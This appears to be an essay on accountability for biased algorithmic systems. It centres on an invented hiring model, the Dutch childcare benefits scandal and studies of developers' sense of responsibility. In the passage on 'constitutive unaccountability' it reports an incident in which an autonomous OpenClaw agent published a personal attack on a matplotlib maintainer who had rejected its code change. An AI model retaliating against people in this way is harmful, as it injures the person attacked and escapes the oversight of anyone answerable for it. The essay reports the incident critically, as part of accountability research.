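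In the hiring example, the supplier could release the pre-trained model under a licence that disclaims all liability. The developer could limit its liability to one month's fees and refuse to reveal the labels. The employer would then have little to tell the applicants and would bear almost all the cost of any liability to them.

Such terms can be reasonable between companies. A supplier that gives a model away can't foresee everything people will do with it, and an employer might accept a limit on liability in return for a lower price. But the applicants didn't agree to any of these contracts or get anything in return. And as Cooper and colleagues point out, a company that isn't legally liable may still have a moral responsibility to answer for what it sold.

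They favour strict liability for a range of harms that many hands produce, though David thought it unjust for software. Whoever is best placed to prevent the harm would have to pay for it, so victims would no longer bear the cost of "bad luck". This would give the developer a good reason to compare miss rates before release. But it wouldn't guarantee the applicants an explanation, because a company that pays without a finding of fault may never have to discuss what it did.

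### How "bug" and "within specification" take turns

In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues describe how a company could "see-saw" between two excuses. Suppose a qualified applicant from B complains about her rejection. The developer replies that the model is 90% accurate, as promised. She objects that an average doesn't explain why the model rejected her. The developer then calls her rejection a bug and says all software has bugs. She asks which part was faulty and who should have caught it. The developer looks, finds nothing wrong with the code, and returns to the first excuse, that the model is within its expected error rate and therefore working to specification.

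The developer can keep this up only if nobody pursues either answer. If the rejection was a bug, the developer should be able to name the requirement the model broke and explain how the fault was missed. If the model was within specification, whoever approved the error rate can explain that decision. A forum could ask to see the written specification before it discusses the individual case. In the hiring example, this would settle the matter quickly because the gap in miss rates is far above the specified limit. A developer that had promised only overall accuracy could resist for longer, but it would have to defend promising nothing else.

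The forum doesn't have to blame anyone. If the model had missed 10% of qualified people in both groups, the forum might have accepted the developer's reasons for not aiming for a lower error rate, especially if the employer offered a human review. The applicant would still have had an answer, even though her rejection was nobody's fault.

### Whether fairness researchers weakened the barriers

Cooper and colleagues see research on fair machine learning as evidence that the barriers to accountability can be weakened. They argue that computer scientists could have dismissed unfairness as a bug, or blamed it on the nature of machine learning and accepted some amount of it. Instead, researchers mostly traced it to biased or unbalanced training data and expected model builders to correct for it. But Cooper and colleagues also criticize much of the technical work for developing training methods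 that could cope with biased data "instead of treating unfairness as an aspect of accountability".

Tramèr and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both called unfairness a bug, so the claim that researchers didn't is literally false. But they used the word to demand tests and repairs, not to avoid blame. If the claim means that researchers refused to excuse unfairness, it is well supported.

It is less clear that this weakened the barriers, because biased data can also become an excuse. Cooper and colleagues say the historical biases in training data are arguably "pervasive" and "unavoidable", which is close to how people in Nissenbaum's essay talk about bugs. A developer who says the data were biased has named a cause, but somebody chose those data, and in the health-care case somebody also chose cost as the target.

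The paper doesn't measure whether developers became more willing to answer for unfair systems. The face-analysis audits are some evidence that expectations had changed, since the companies that *Gender Shades* named soon improved their programs. Bad publicity is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but a company can release a better version without explaining why it sold the old one.

The criticism of technical work is fair when applied to research on training methods, but not to the whole field. Reweighting the hiring records, for example, addresses the gap in miss rates, so it partly answers the question "for what", but it doesn't settle who should explain the gap, to whom, or what they would have to disclose. Researchers have also audited commercial products and published the results. Cooper and colleagues discuss audits, documentation standards and impact assessments as work on accountability,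 and they presented their paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

The words "instead of" also make repair and accountability sound more opposed than they are. To judge whether a developer could have done better, a forum needs to know which repairs were available and what drawbacks they had. In the hiring example, a developer that knew what a lower cut-off for B would achieve but left the gap in place would have a specific decision to defend, perhaps by citing the legal risk.

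A field can weaken the barriers to accountability while paying too little attention to accountability itself, because removing an excuse doesn't create an obligation. Researchers made unfairness harder to dismiss, but a published training method doesn't give rejected applicants the power to question anyone.

### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

Cooper and colleagues write about barriers that better standards, audits and institutions could weaken. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) think this is too optimistic, arguing that some combinations of people, systems and institutions leave nobody able to answer for what happens, however hard anyone tries, which they call constitutive unaccountability. (This is a different group from the Nguyen and colleagues who tried out fairness testing tools.)

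The argument, which draws on the philosopher John Searle, is that being accountable is an institutional status, like being a company director. Whatever their expertise, a person becomes a director only when an institution confers the position, and it does so only on those it expects to be capable of the job. An accountable actor has to be able to justify its conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, so if no such actor is available, no one can be held accountable.

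To find out when this happens, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 15 papers selected from a search with 472 results and from the papers' citations. They also reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on both social and technical questions. From the papers and interviews, the researchers identified 20 conditions in nine categories and turned each into a question an auditor could ask.

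Some of the conditions Nguyen and colleagues describe are familiar, such as the spread of responsibility within and between companies. Others go beyond Nissenbaum's barriers. In one, which they call nominal responsibility, the person formally responsible has no authority to intervene. In another, the people who build or run a system don't know that ethical or professional standards exist. This condition came up only in the interviews, and it suggests that writing more standards wouldn't help much by itself. The researchers also found that conditions reinforce one another. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand and therefore harder to oversee.

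They tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out long tasks with little supervision, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In a well-known incident included in the case, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a prominent software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a humanlike identity on several websites, and OpenClaw's default template for agents includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

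The objection is right that a program can't feel remorse or go to prison, and better engineering may not change that. But Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet already made this point, which shows only that the program is the wrong party to hold to account. As one interviewee said, if a dog bites you, you sue its owner.

Nguyen and colleagues accept much of this reply. They place the conditions on a continuum. Companies can deal with some through existing measures, such as allocating responsibilities clearly. Most would require new rules or incentives, which are possible but contested. Accountability is conceptually impossible only where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities. They suggest that governments could then make people liable regardless of fault or restrict the system's use, but this would only relocate or contain the problem.

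That seems too pessimistic if the person who runs the system also has a duty to explain. The operator of the OpenClaw agent might be unable to say why it wrote the attack, but they could explain why they let it publish without supervision. That decision was their own conduct, and a forum could judge it.

The argument also risks being true by definition. Nguyen and colleagues hold that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement persists. But if a government made operators answerable by requiring them to register their agents, that would count as changing the arrangement. The score of 17 out of 20 needs some caution too. Two of the questions are whether the AI has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or learn from consequences, and the answers would be the same for a spreadsheet. As the paper acknowledges, OpenClaw was also an unusually autonomous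 system, so a high score was to be expected.

The questions are still useful because an organisation can ask them before anyone is harmed. In the hiring example, applicants can identify both the employer and the developer, so the extreme case doesn't arise. But the employer might have made a junior recruiter responsible for the model's decisions without letting her suspend it or see how it was tested, so she couldn't explain those decisions to applicants. Before signing the contract, the employer could check who has the authority to switch the model off and the information to explain its decisions, and make that person answerable for them.

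## What a repair leaves undone

A company that discovers that its model is unfair usually changes the software, issues a statement and perhaps moves a manager to another job. Because these responses come together, it is hard to tell what the repair achieved and what came from someone answering for the problem. Two thought experiments based on the hiring example separate the two effects.

### An overnight fix and a resignation

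Suppose the developer fixes the model overnight. The miss rate in group B falls from 25% to 12%, close to the 10% in group A. Nobody contacts the 75 qualified applicants from B whom the old version rejected, and they never learn that anything was wrong.

Suppose instead that the employer keeps using the model unchanged. The manager who approved its release meets the 75 and explains that she skipped the comparison between groups because the launch was already late. She answers their questions, apologises and resigns.

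The 75 could reasonably want an explanation, a new review of their applications, compensation for what they lost, and some assurance that it won't happen again.

| | Model fixed overnight | Manager resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None | Yes, with a chance to ask questions |
| Reconsideration | None | None |
| Compensation | None | None |
| Prevention | Smaller gap for new applicants | None while the model stays in use |

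If the next 2,000 applicants resemble the last, the repaired model will wrongly reject 36 people from B, compared with 75 under the old one. The fix would prevent 39 wrongful rejections in each such round of hiring, and the apology would prevent none. But the fix changes only this model. Under the company's release process, a fairness test can still be skipped when a launch is late, and without the manager's explanation nobody may notice that.

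Reconsideration would be the easiest of the missing items to add. If the engineers made the repair by lowering the cut-off for B, the employer could run the old applications through the new version in minutes. It would find 99 people it had rejected but would now accept, 39 of them qualified. Some of the jobs may be gone, but the employer could invite these people to apply for the next ones.

Compensation is harder to work out. Without the gap, 45 of the 75 would have been accepted, but nobody can say which 45. Suppose each acceptance was worth $20,000. Paying all 75 in full would cost $1.5 million, including payments to 30 people who would have been rejected anyway. Paying each person 60% would cost $900,000, the same as paying 45 people in full, but each of the 45 would get $8,000 too little.

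*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to harm from AI systems into four kinds. Recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention deals with it before it occurs. "Repair" here means correcting the harm, not the software, so the overnight fix would be recourse. The only thing the 75 got from the manager was an explanation, which isn't one of the four responses.

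### The people already harmed

The simplest argument that repair isn't enough is that it comes too late for past victims. A new version of the model changes only the decisions people make with it, and the employer has already turned the 75 away.

How much this matters depends on whether the decision will be made again. A patient whom the health-care algorithm overlooked might qualify for extra care once the developer changes the target, but she can't get back the year she missed. A defendant who has already spent three months in jail because of a wrong risk score gains nothing from a better one. Job applicants are somewhere in between.

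The argument shows that repair isn't enough, but it doesn't show that accountability would be. The manager's resignation didn't get any of the 75 a job or any money. The manager's explanation does have a practical use, because an applicant who doesn't know that a faulty model rejected her has no reason to complain or ask for a second look. The overnight fix could make complaining harder. If the developer overwrites the old version and its records, an applicant who becomes suspicious a year later can't show how the model treated her. A developer in a hurry to fix the model should at least keep a copy of the old one.

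### Whether the system should exist

Another argument, which Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made in a 2018 essay, is that a repair takes the system's purpose for granted. Their title calls "solving" bias a seductive diversion. In LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, the law professor Frank Pasquale quotes them asking "Which systems really deserve to be built?" and who gets to decide. He describes a first wave of critics who try to improve existing systems and a second wave who ask whether anyone should use them at all.

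Face recognition is the strongest example for the second wave. Engineers can reduce the error rate for a minority by adding more of its members' faces to the training data. But if the police use the program to oppress that minority, the repaired program will do more damage because it recognises them more reliably.

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement in which people make decisions, including the officials, the appeals and the wider society, so it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair. He cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where a risk assessment for bail benefited white defendants more than Black ones. The tool wasn't more racially biased than the judges' own discretion, and within any one county Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. The disparity arose because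 judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, and adjusting the tool's error rates would not have addressed that.

Narayanan also asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people for crimes they haven't committed yet might still be unjust. To try to measure this, Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that, by the researchers' estimate, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If that's right, detaining people on the basis of such a tool would be unjustified even if its error rates were the same for every group.

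Narayanan's main complaint about hiring is that many screening tools may not work. Journalists who tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants from videos, found that adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face produced much higher scores. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. He suspects employers use the tools to avoid admitting they don't know how to hire, and calls making such tools fair "a bandage for a bandage".

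The invented hiring model escapes part of this criticism because it is right about 90% of applicants. Calling its fairness a category error also seems too strong. When a score alone decides who is rejected, a gap in the model's miss rates is also a gap in how applicants are treated. Narayanan's point fits Kentucky better, because judges there decided how to act on the scores. He also objects that employers mostly impose automated screening on low-paid workers and rarely on the engineers who build it, and equalizing the hiring model's miss rates wouldn't change that.

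It isn't clear that repairing bias distracts anyone from the question of purpose. Narayanan admits it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. Sometimes looking for bias leads a company to drop a system. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding it was biased against women, and Twitter stopped using its cropping model for ordinary photos on phones. Pasquale thinks the two waves have mostly helped each other so far.

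The resignation doesn't settle the question of purpose either. The manager could explain everything about the fifteen-point gap without anyone asking whether the employer should screen people this way. To raise that question, the applicants would need a forum that can decide against using the system. Powles and Nissenbaum ask for similar mechanisms, "external to companies and accessible to populations".

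### Glitches and lasting inequality

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin objects to the idea of a glitch as a brief interruption of an otherwise sound system. In a passage of *Race after Technology* (2019) reproduced in CUNY's *Critical Design and Data Stories*, she suggests treating glitches as "a kind of signal of how the system operates". Meredith Broussard makes a related argument in *More than a Glitch* (2023). According to a review in American Scientist (2023), she defines a glitch as "a temporary blip" and says technology's promoters use the idea to present each case of bias as a one-off.

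One of her examples is the National Football League, which used race in the formulas that set payments to former players with brain injuries. As a result, Black players received thousands of dollars less. The league removed race from the formulas and paid penalties after a federal judge ordered it to. According to the review, fixing one blip at a time does not solve a structural problem.

In the hiring example, if the gap came from a branch that used a reversed rating scale, the cause was a glitch, and correcting the column removes it. But if managers had underrated people from B for years, the gap is evidence about the employer, and even after a repair the managers' next ratings would make people from B look less capable. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) urges people who worry about biased systems to study how society keeps reproducing inequality in this way. An engineer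 can't know whether a gap is a glitch until someone has traced its cause, and closing the gap before then may destroy the evidence.

Tracing the cause back to society also makes accountability harder. If a gap reflects centuries of discrimination, a developer can say that it didn't cause that discrimination. Benjamin anticipates part of this defence, and a review in E3W quotes her as saying that a "lack of intention" to harm is "not a viable alibi". But she still needs an account of how much responsibility any one company bears. Narayanan raises this question about Amazon's same-day delivery, for which white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. He thinks that no definition of fairness can settle how far Amazon should make up for the country's past, and that the public has to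 decide this through politics.

So a company can answer for whether it checked for an inequality it inherited, what it found and what it chose to do, but not for the whole inequality. A forum that demanded an account of the whole would probably learn very little. Broussard wants some systems banned, but she also sees a place for repair. She recommends audits and supports some software for reducing bias, provided that people keep it staffed and up to date.

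### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents apply to the tax authority for help with childcare costs. From 2013 the authority used a learned model to give each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that lacking it raised the score, and that the officials who reviewed a flagged application were not told why the model had flagged it.

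In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality, both in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud, was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had already made a repair in October 2018, when it stopped using nationality in the risk model.

The repair dealt with a small part of the problem. Many parents had come under suspicion for other reasons, such as the authority's investigation of their childminding agency. The worst harm came from what officials did next. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes the results as serious financial trouble, divorces and the removal of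 children from their parents. A model that flagged Dutch and foreign parents at the same rate would have sent a fairer mix of people into the same process. Narayanan uses the scandal as an example of harm caused by a lack of appeals and other safeguards, which bias audits don't supply.

The people who answered for it were mostly at the top. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million later that year. The resignation looks much like the manager's in the thought experiment. It was a real consequence, but it didn't pay anyone's debts, and Rutte went on to lead the next government.

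Compensation came through a separate recovery operation. The government had decided in 2020 to compensate victims, expecting a few thousand. By June 2026, 44,000 people had received compensation, which starts at €30,000. Palmen (2026), a progress report by the state secretary in charge, also covers debt relief, support from municipalities, and separate schemes for children, former partners and surviving relatives.

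Six years on, the operation is still unfinished. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from February, announced that officials had completed the last full assessments of parents' cases. But parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment were still waiting. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. SGH, a foundation that handles some of these claims, was settling about 300 a month in September and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would settle fewer than half of its claims in time. In October the government proposed a law to set clearer steps and deadlines, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

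The government had promised to re-examine the files of all the children taken from affected families by the authorities, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this wouldn't happen for the time being. The courts are still working out whom the State owes. In an interim judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held that the State had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. According to van Arendonk's *Rechter oordeelt* (2026), the court found that the State could have foreseen the harm to them. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have since questioned the government about the ruling that the State is liable for the children's losses (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

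The newspaper NRC, as summarised by NL Times, reported in June that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents weren't victims. The government had counted parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their benefits without first sending a letter, because that gave them no chance to defend themselves. But the authority's records showed that many of these parents had received letters. At €30,000 each, the mistaken payments would come to at least €600 million. The ministry didn't explicitly deny the report, but replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. It isn't asking for the money back. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that the payments delayed help for the real victims.

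It's understandable that the government chose to believe parents after harming so many by disbelieving them. An employer would be making the same kind of choice if it paid all 75 rejected applicants without asking which 45 had lost out because of the gap. This would cost the employer some money, but with tens of thousands of people and a limited number of caseworkers, it can also make the worst-affected people wait several years.

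### Why repair might come first

The Dutch dates also support fixing the software first. The tax authority removed nationality from the model more than two years before the cabinet resigned, and about nine years before the current target for settling the last claims. If it had waited for an inquiry to decide who was responsible, the model would have gone on penalising foreign parents. In the hiring example, 39 qualified people in B miss out on an acceptance in each round of applications that passes while lawyers argue.

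Some critics reject this reasoning for systems they consider unjust in themselves. An article in Prospect on prisons and policing argues that people who build less oppressive algorithms still help to perpetuate an unjust system. That is a good reason not to improve a tool if the improvement will keep it in use longer, but a weak reason to leave a gap in place when the employer would keep using the model anyway.

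People can also still ask questions after the model is fixed, as long as the developer keeps the old version and its records. But the fix could remove the pressure to ask them, as may have happened with the health-care algorithm.

### Reviews without individual blame

Another worry about accountability is that people who expect blame will hide faults. If the last person who reported a problem lost her job, an engineer who notices the fifteen-point gap after release will probably keep quiet, and the model will go on rejecting people unfairly.

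Aviation has dealt with this by separating learning from punishment. Under international rules, air accident investigations aim only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. Software companies, including Google, hold "blameless postmortems" after failures. Participants assume their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew, and look for what made the mistake easy to make.

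In the hiring example, such a review might find that the engineer checked only overall accuracy because the release form required nothing else. It might also find that the tester wanted to compare groups but had no data on group membership, and that the sales team had promised a date that left no time to collect it. The company could then change the form, get the data and stop promising dates before testing. It would learn less from accepting the manager's resignation, which might leave all three causes in place.

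Whether this is accountability depends on who hears the explanation. In an internal review, the engineers explain themselves to colleagues, and the company judges its own conduct. The applicants can't ask anything and may never know the review took place, so the company hasn't accounted to them. If the company has to send the findings to a regulator that can question it, publish a judgement and order changes, then it is accountable to the regulator under Bovens's definition, and no engineer has to take the blame.

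Protection from blame seems to need two limits. It makes sense for honest mistakes, but not for an engineer who saw the gap and falsified the test report, so somebody still has to judge which kind of case it is. The people who set the deadlines and decide what to do with reports from their subordinates need protection least, yet a rule that excused everyone equally would mostly benefit them.

The Dutch recovery operation shows why the second limit matters. According to NRC's sources, politicians and senior officials were so afraid of being accused again of treating citizens unfairly that they wouldn't admit how many payments were mistaken. This supports the claim that people hide faults when they fear blame. But lower-level officials had warned about the letters from the beginning, and their superiors repeatedly ignored them. Encouraging more people to speak up wouldn't have solved that problem.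 Somebody needed the power to make the superiors explain why they hadn't acted.

Confidentiality is harder to settle. Engineers will say less to the review if applicants can use their statements in court, but without those statements the applicants may lose their best evidence. The company could keep individual statements confidential and still disclose the miss rates, the test results, the date it learned of the gap and the name of the executive who approved the release. With those facts, the 75 could ask for a second look at their applications without knowing which engineer had skipped the test.

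## What developers feel responsible for

Nissenbaum's warning about the word "bug" is partly a prediction that once people call a failure a bug, nobody will feel obliged to answer for it. The opposite is also plausible, because fixing bugs is part of a programmer's job, and a developer might take a bug report more seriously than a lecture on discrimination.

Both predictions assume that how someone describes a problem affects what developers feel responsible for, and that this feeling affects what they do. Suppose a tester at the software company finds the fifteen-point gap in the hiring model's miss rates. She could report a fairness bug, or she could write that the company owes 75 qualified people an explanation. The wording might change how responsible the engineer who reads the report feels, which might change what he does. But he could also feel responsible and have no time to act, or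 repair the model only because his manager told him to. So researchers can't tell what developers would do just by asking how they feel, or why developers wrote their code as they did just by examining it.

### Interviews with 27 AI engineers

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies and universities and in open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI often call for engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The participants readily agreed that AI can do harm, but often thought that dealing with that harm was beyond their control or somebody else's job, usually somebody outside their team.

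Widder and Nafus explain this mainly by modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can build and change separately. A programmer who uses a module needs to know its inputs and outputs, but not how it works inside. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because nobody can keep a whole large system in mind. But an engineer who has learned not to worry about the inside of other people's modules may also feel that she needn't worry about what other people do with hers.

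The participants' reasons depended on where they worked in the supply chain. One researcher had developed a general way to tune machine learning models and was pleased that its applications were potentially endless. When the interviewer asked whether any uses would concern him, he could think only of the ways people can abuse any machine learning. One participant compared his position to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels.

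Another engineer built a demonstration of machine translation from existing components. He knew that translations can be biased, but he expected people to judge the demonstration by its speed and accuracy, so he didn't think checking for bias was up to him. He assumed the next engineer would know about the problem, and he held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. A technical lead worked closer to the users, at a firm that makes virtual-reality services for the defence industry. He was glad that program managers dealt with the customers, which he said let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

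In the hiring example, engineers at the supplier could say that their language model is a general tool, those at the developer that the employer makes the decisions, and those at the employer that they only bought the product. Each statement is partly true, but if everyone acts on theirs, nobody compares the miss rates. People caught up in this problem of many hands may not feel that they are avoiding responsibility. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, not making an excuse.

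The participants did deal with harms that were publicly well known and that they could turn into a separate piece of work. Narrowly defined bias and privacy met both conditions, partly because of *Gender Shades* and the European Union's data protection law. A researcher who worked on AI for the military was interested in mathematically measurable bias in weapons, but was less concerned about bias in his customers' decisions about whom to target.

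That exception is the best evidence in the interviews for calling unfairness a bug. An engineer can measure a gap in miss rates, test for it and probably fix it, so she can accept it as her problem. But whether an employer should screen people with this model isn't a question that belongs to anyone's module. Calling unfairness a bug may therefore make developers feel more responsible, but for a smaller problem. The interviews suggest this but can't establish it, because Widder and Nafus didn't test whether changing how a problem is described changes how responsible developers feel.

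Ethics tasks that didn't fit into a module often went undone or became low-status paperwork. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a document describing a model's performance and limits. A participant at another company said he was given no time for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

The same people could feel differently when they stopped thinking as engineers. One found it hard to answer friends who asked whether his work helped drones kill people. A client asked another developer to build software that tracked garment workers' movements. She watched the training videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. Widder and Nafus point out that she may have been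 the only person on the team who looked at the videos. In her case, seeing the workers seems to have mattered more than how anyone labelled the problem.

### An experiment on programmers' intentions

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, tested the effect of describing programmers' responsibilities in different ways. They recruited 263 programmers living in the United States through a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly gave each one of two short texts. Both texts claimed to report what leading AI experts agree on. According to one, programmers have a technical job, fairness is the responsibility of specialised teams, companies and governments, and autonomous systems will eventually be responsible for their own decisions. According to the other, a programmer's job is both technical and ethical, and programmers share a responsibility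 for bias that machines can't take over.

The participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Seven statements measured how responsible they felt for making AI fair, and nine measured whether they intended to correct bias, for example by speaking up for minority groups. Four more measured how much they accepted inequality between social groups, and Román Almánzar and colleagues split the participants in half by their answers to those four.

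| Average answer | Told that bias is other people's job | Told that programmers share the responsibility | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | 4.80 | 5.57 | 0.50 |
| Intention to correct bias | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| Intention, half more accepting of inequality | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |
| Intention, half less accepting of inequality | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a random programmer from the second group would have a stronger intention than a random one from the first about 61% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

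Almost all of the effect came from programmers who were more accepting of inequality. The others had strong intentions whichever text they read. This is encouraging, since the text had the most influence on people who would otherwise have done the least. However, participants rated the statements about inequality after reading the text, so it may have influenced which half some of them were placed in.

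The experiment had no neutral text, so it can't show whether one text raised people's intentions or the other lowered them. If reading that bias isn't their job lowered people's intentions, companies should stop telling programmers this, but telling them that bias is their job might achieve little.

The participants could also easily guess which answers each text favoured. Someone who has just agreed that she feels personally responsible for reducing bias would find it awkward to say that she won't do anything about it. Although the paper's title refers to AI programmers, participants only had to be computer programmers, so some may never have trained a model.

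The experiment varied who was said to be responsible for bias, but not the kind of problem it was described as. Neither text called it a bug or mentioned a regulator or anyone else who could demand an explanation. So the experiment supports the link between how bias is described and how responsible programmers feel only when the description is very direct, with experts telling programmers whether they are responsible. Its evidence for the link with action is weaker, because it measured only intentions.

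Participants who read that programmers share the responsibility were also more likely to believe that programmers can correct bias (5.18 compared with 4.66). But when Román Almánzar and colleagues considered this belief together with felt responsibility, only felt responsibility predicted people's intentions. If that holds more generally, calling a problem a bug may convince developers that they can fix it, but that won't be enough unless they also think it is theirs to fix.

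### Experiments on decisions and code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people in computing, has a code of ethics that tells its members what they should feel responsible for. NC State (2018) reported an experiment in which reading the code made no significant difference to what 63 students and 105 professional developers said they would do in 11 scenarios. Researchers showed the code to half the participants and told the other half only that ethics are important.

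This doesn't clearly contradict the result about programmers' intentions. With 168 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 or more, and Román Almánzar and colleagues found an effect of 0.39. The control group had also heard that ethics matter, so the two groups' instructions weren't very different. Still, the experiment gives companies no reason to expect much from handing out a code of ethics.

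In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the information on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. They applied their programs to 20,000 people whose true test scores the researchers knew. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group had representative training data, and another had unrepresentative data. The other two had the unrepresentative data and either a reminder that algorithms can be biased, or both the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

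The reminder comes closest to a change in how someone describes the task. It made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. Suppose two women would each score 60 on the test. One program predicts 40 and 60, and another predicts 50 for both. Both programs underrate the women by ten points on average, but the second is more accurate by the usual measure, because its average squared error is 100 instead of 200.

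Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Better data helped the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to rewards, presumably because an extra hour of work achieved more. So their effort depended partly on whether they had the means to do the job well.

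Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Because their study looked at code, it is a reason to be careful with the finding that programmers' attitudes to inequality predict their intentions, although the two studies measured different attitudes. The programming task was also mostly graded homework that affected no real applicants, so the engineers may have felt less responsible than they would at work.

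Managers' reactions matter too, because managers usually decide whether an engineer gets time to repair a model. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) surveyed about 500 Americans with management experience. Each considered two imaginary companies deciding whether to adopt an algorithm, one for hiring and one for lending, and learned that the algorithm produced a gap between groups. Before the second case, a third read an article that treated AI bias as a reflection of society that nobody could fully remove. Another third read an article arguing that algorithms may be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

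The article about society lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations and raised their estimates of the likelihood of lawsuits and bad publicity by 0.19. The article that compared algorithms with people raised recommendations by 0.19 and lowered those estimates by 0.12. Managers who had read that bias was unavoidable remained more reluctant even when they imagined that engineers would spend six months on the problem. Yet the cases were based on real studies in which the existing human process had larger gaps than the algorithm.

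A second survey of about 500 managers came closer to isolating the effect of words. Each manager read an expert's opinion for or against an algorithm, but some versions repeated the expert's points in mathematical notation and attributed the opinion to a physicist instead of a sociologist. The mathematical version lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the opinion was negative, and raised them by 0.27 when it was positive. Presentation can therefore influence managers even when the argument stays the same. In the survey about the two articles, though, the articles seem to have influenced managers through fear of lawsuits and publicity, and the researchers didn't ask whether managers felt responsible for the people affected.

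| Study | What the researchers varied | Was felt responsibility measured? | What they recorded about action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widder and Nafus | Nothing | In interviews | Participants' accounts |
| Román Almánzar and colleagues | Who experts say is responsible | Yes, by survey | Intentions |
| NC State | Whether people read a code of ethics | No | Answers to scenarios |
| Cowgill and colleagues, on programmers | Data, reminders, advice and rewards | No | Finished programs |
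| Cowgill and colleagues, on managers | Arguments about bias and how experts presented them | No | Recommendations in imaginary cases |

None of these studies varied how a problem was described and then measured both how responsible developers felt and what they did. None compared calling a problem a "bug" with demanding an explanation for it.

### What developers say and what their companies do

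In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 that involved people working in industry. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 included controlled experiments. Most of the evidence about developers' sense of responsibility therefore comes from what developers told interviewers.

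In studies published before about 2023, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Later studies found much more awareness. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, who felt their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Companies have also created specialist roles and written internal rules.

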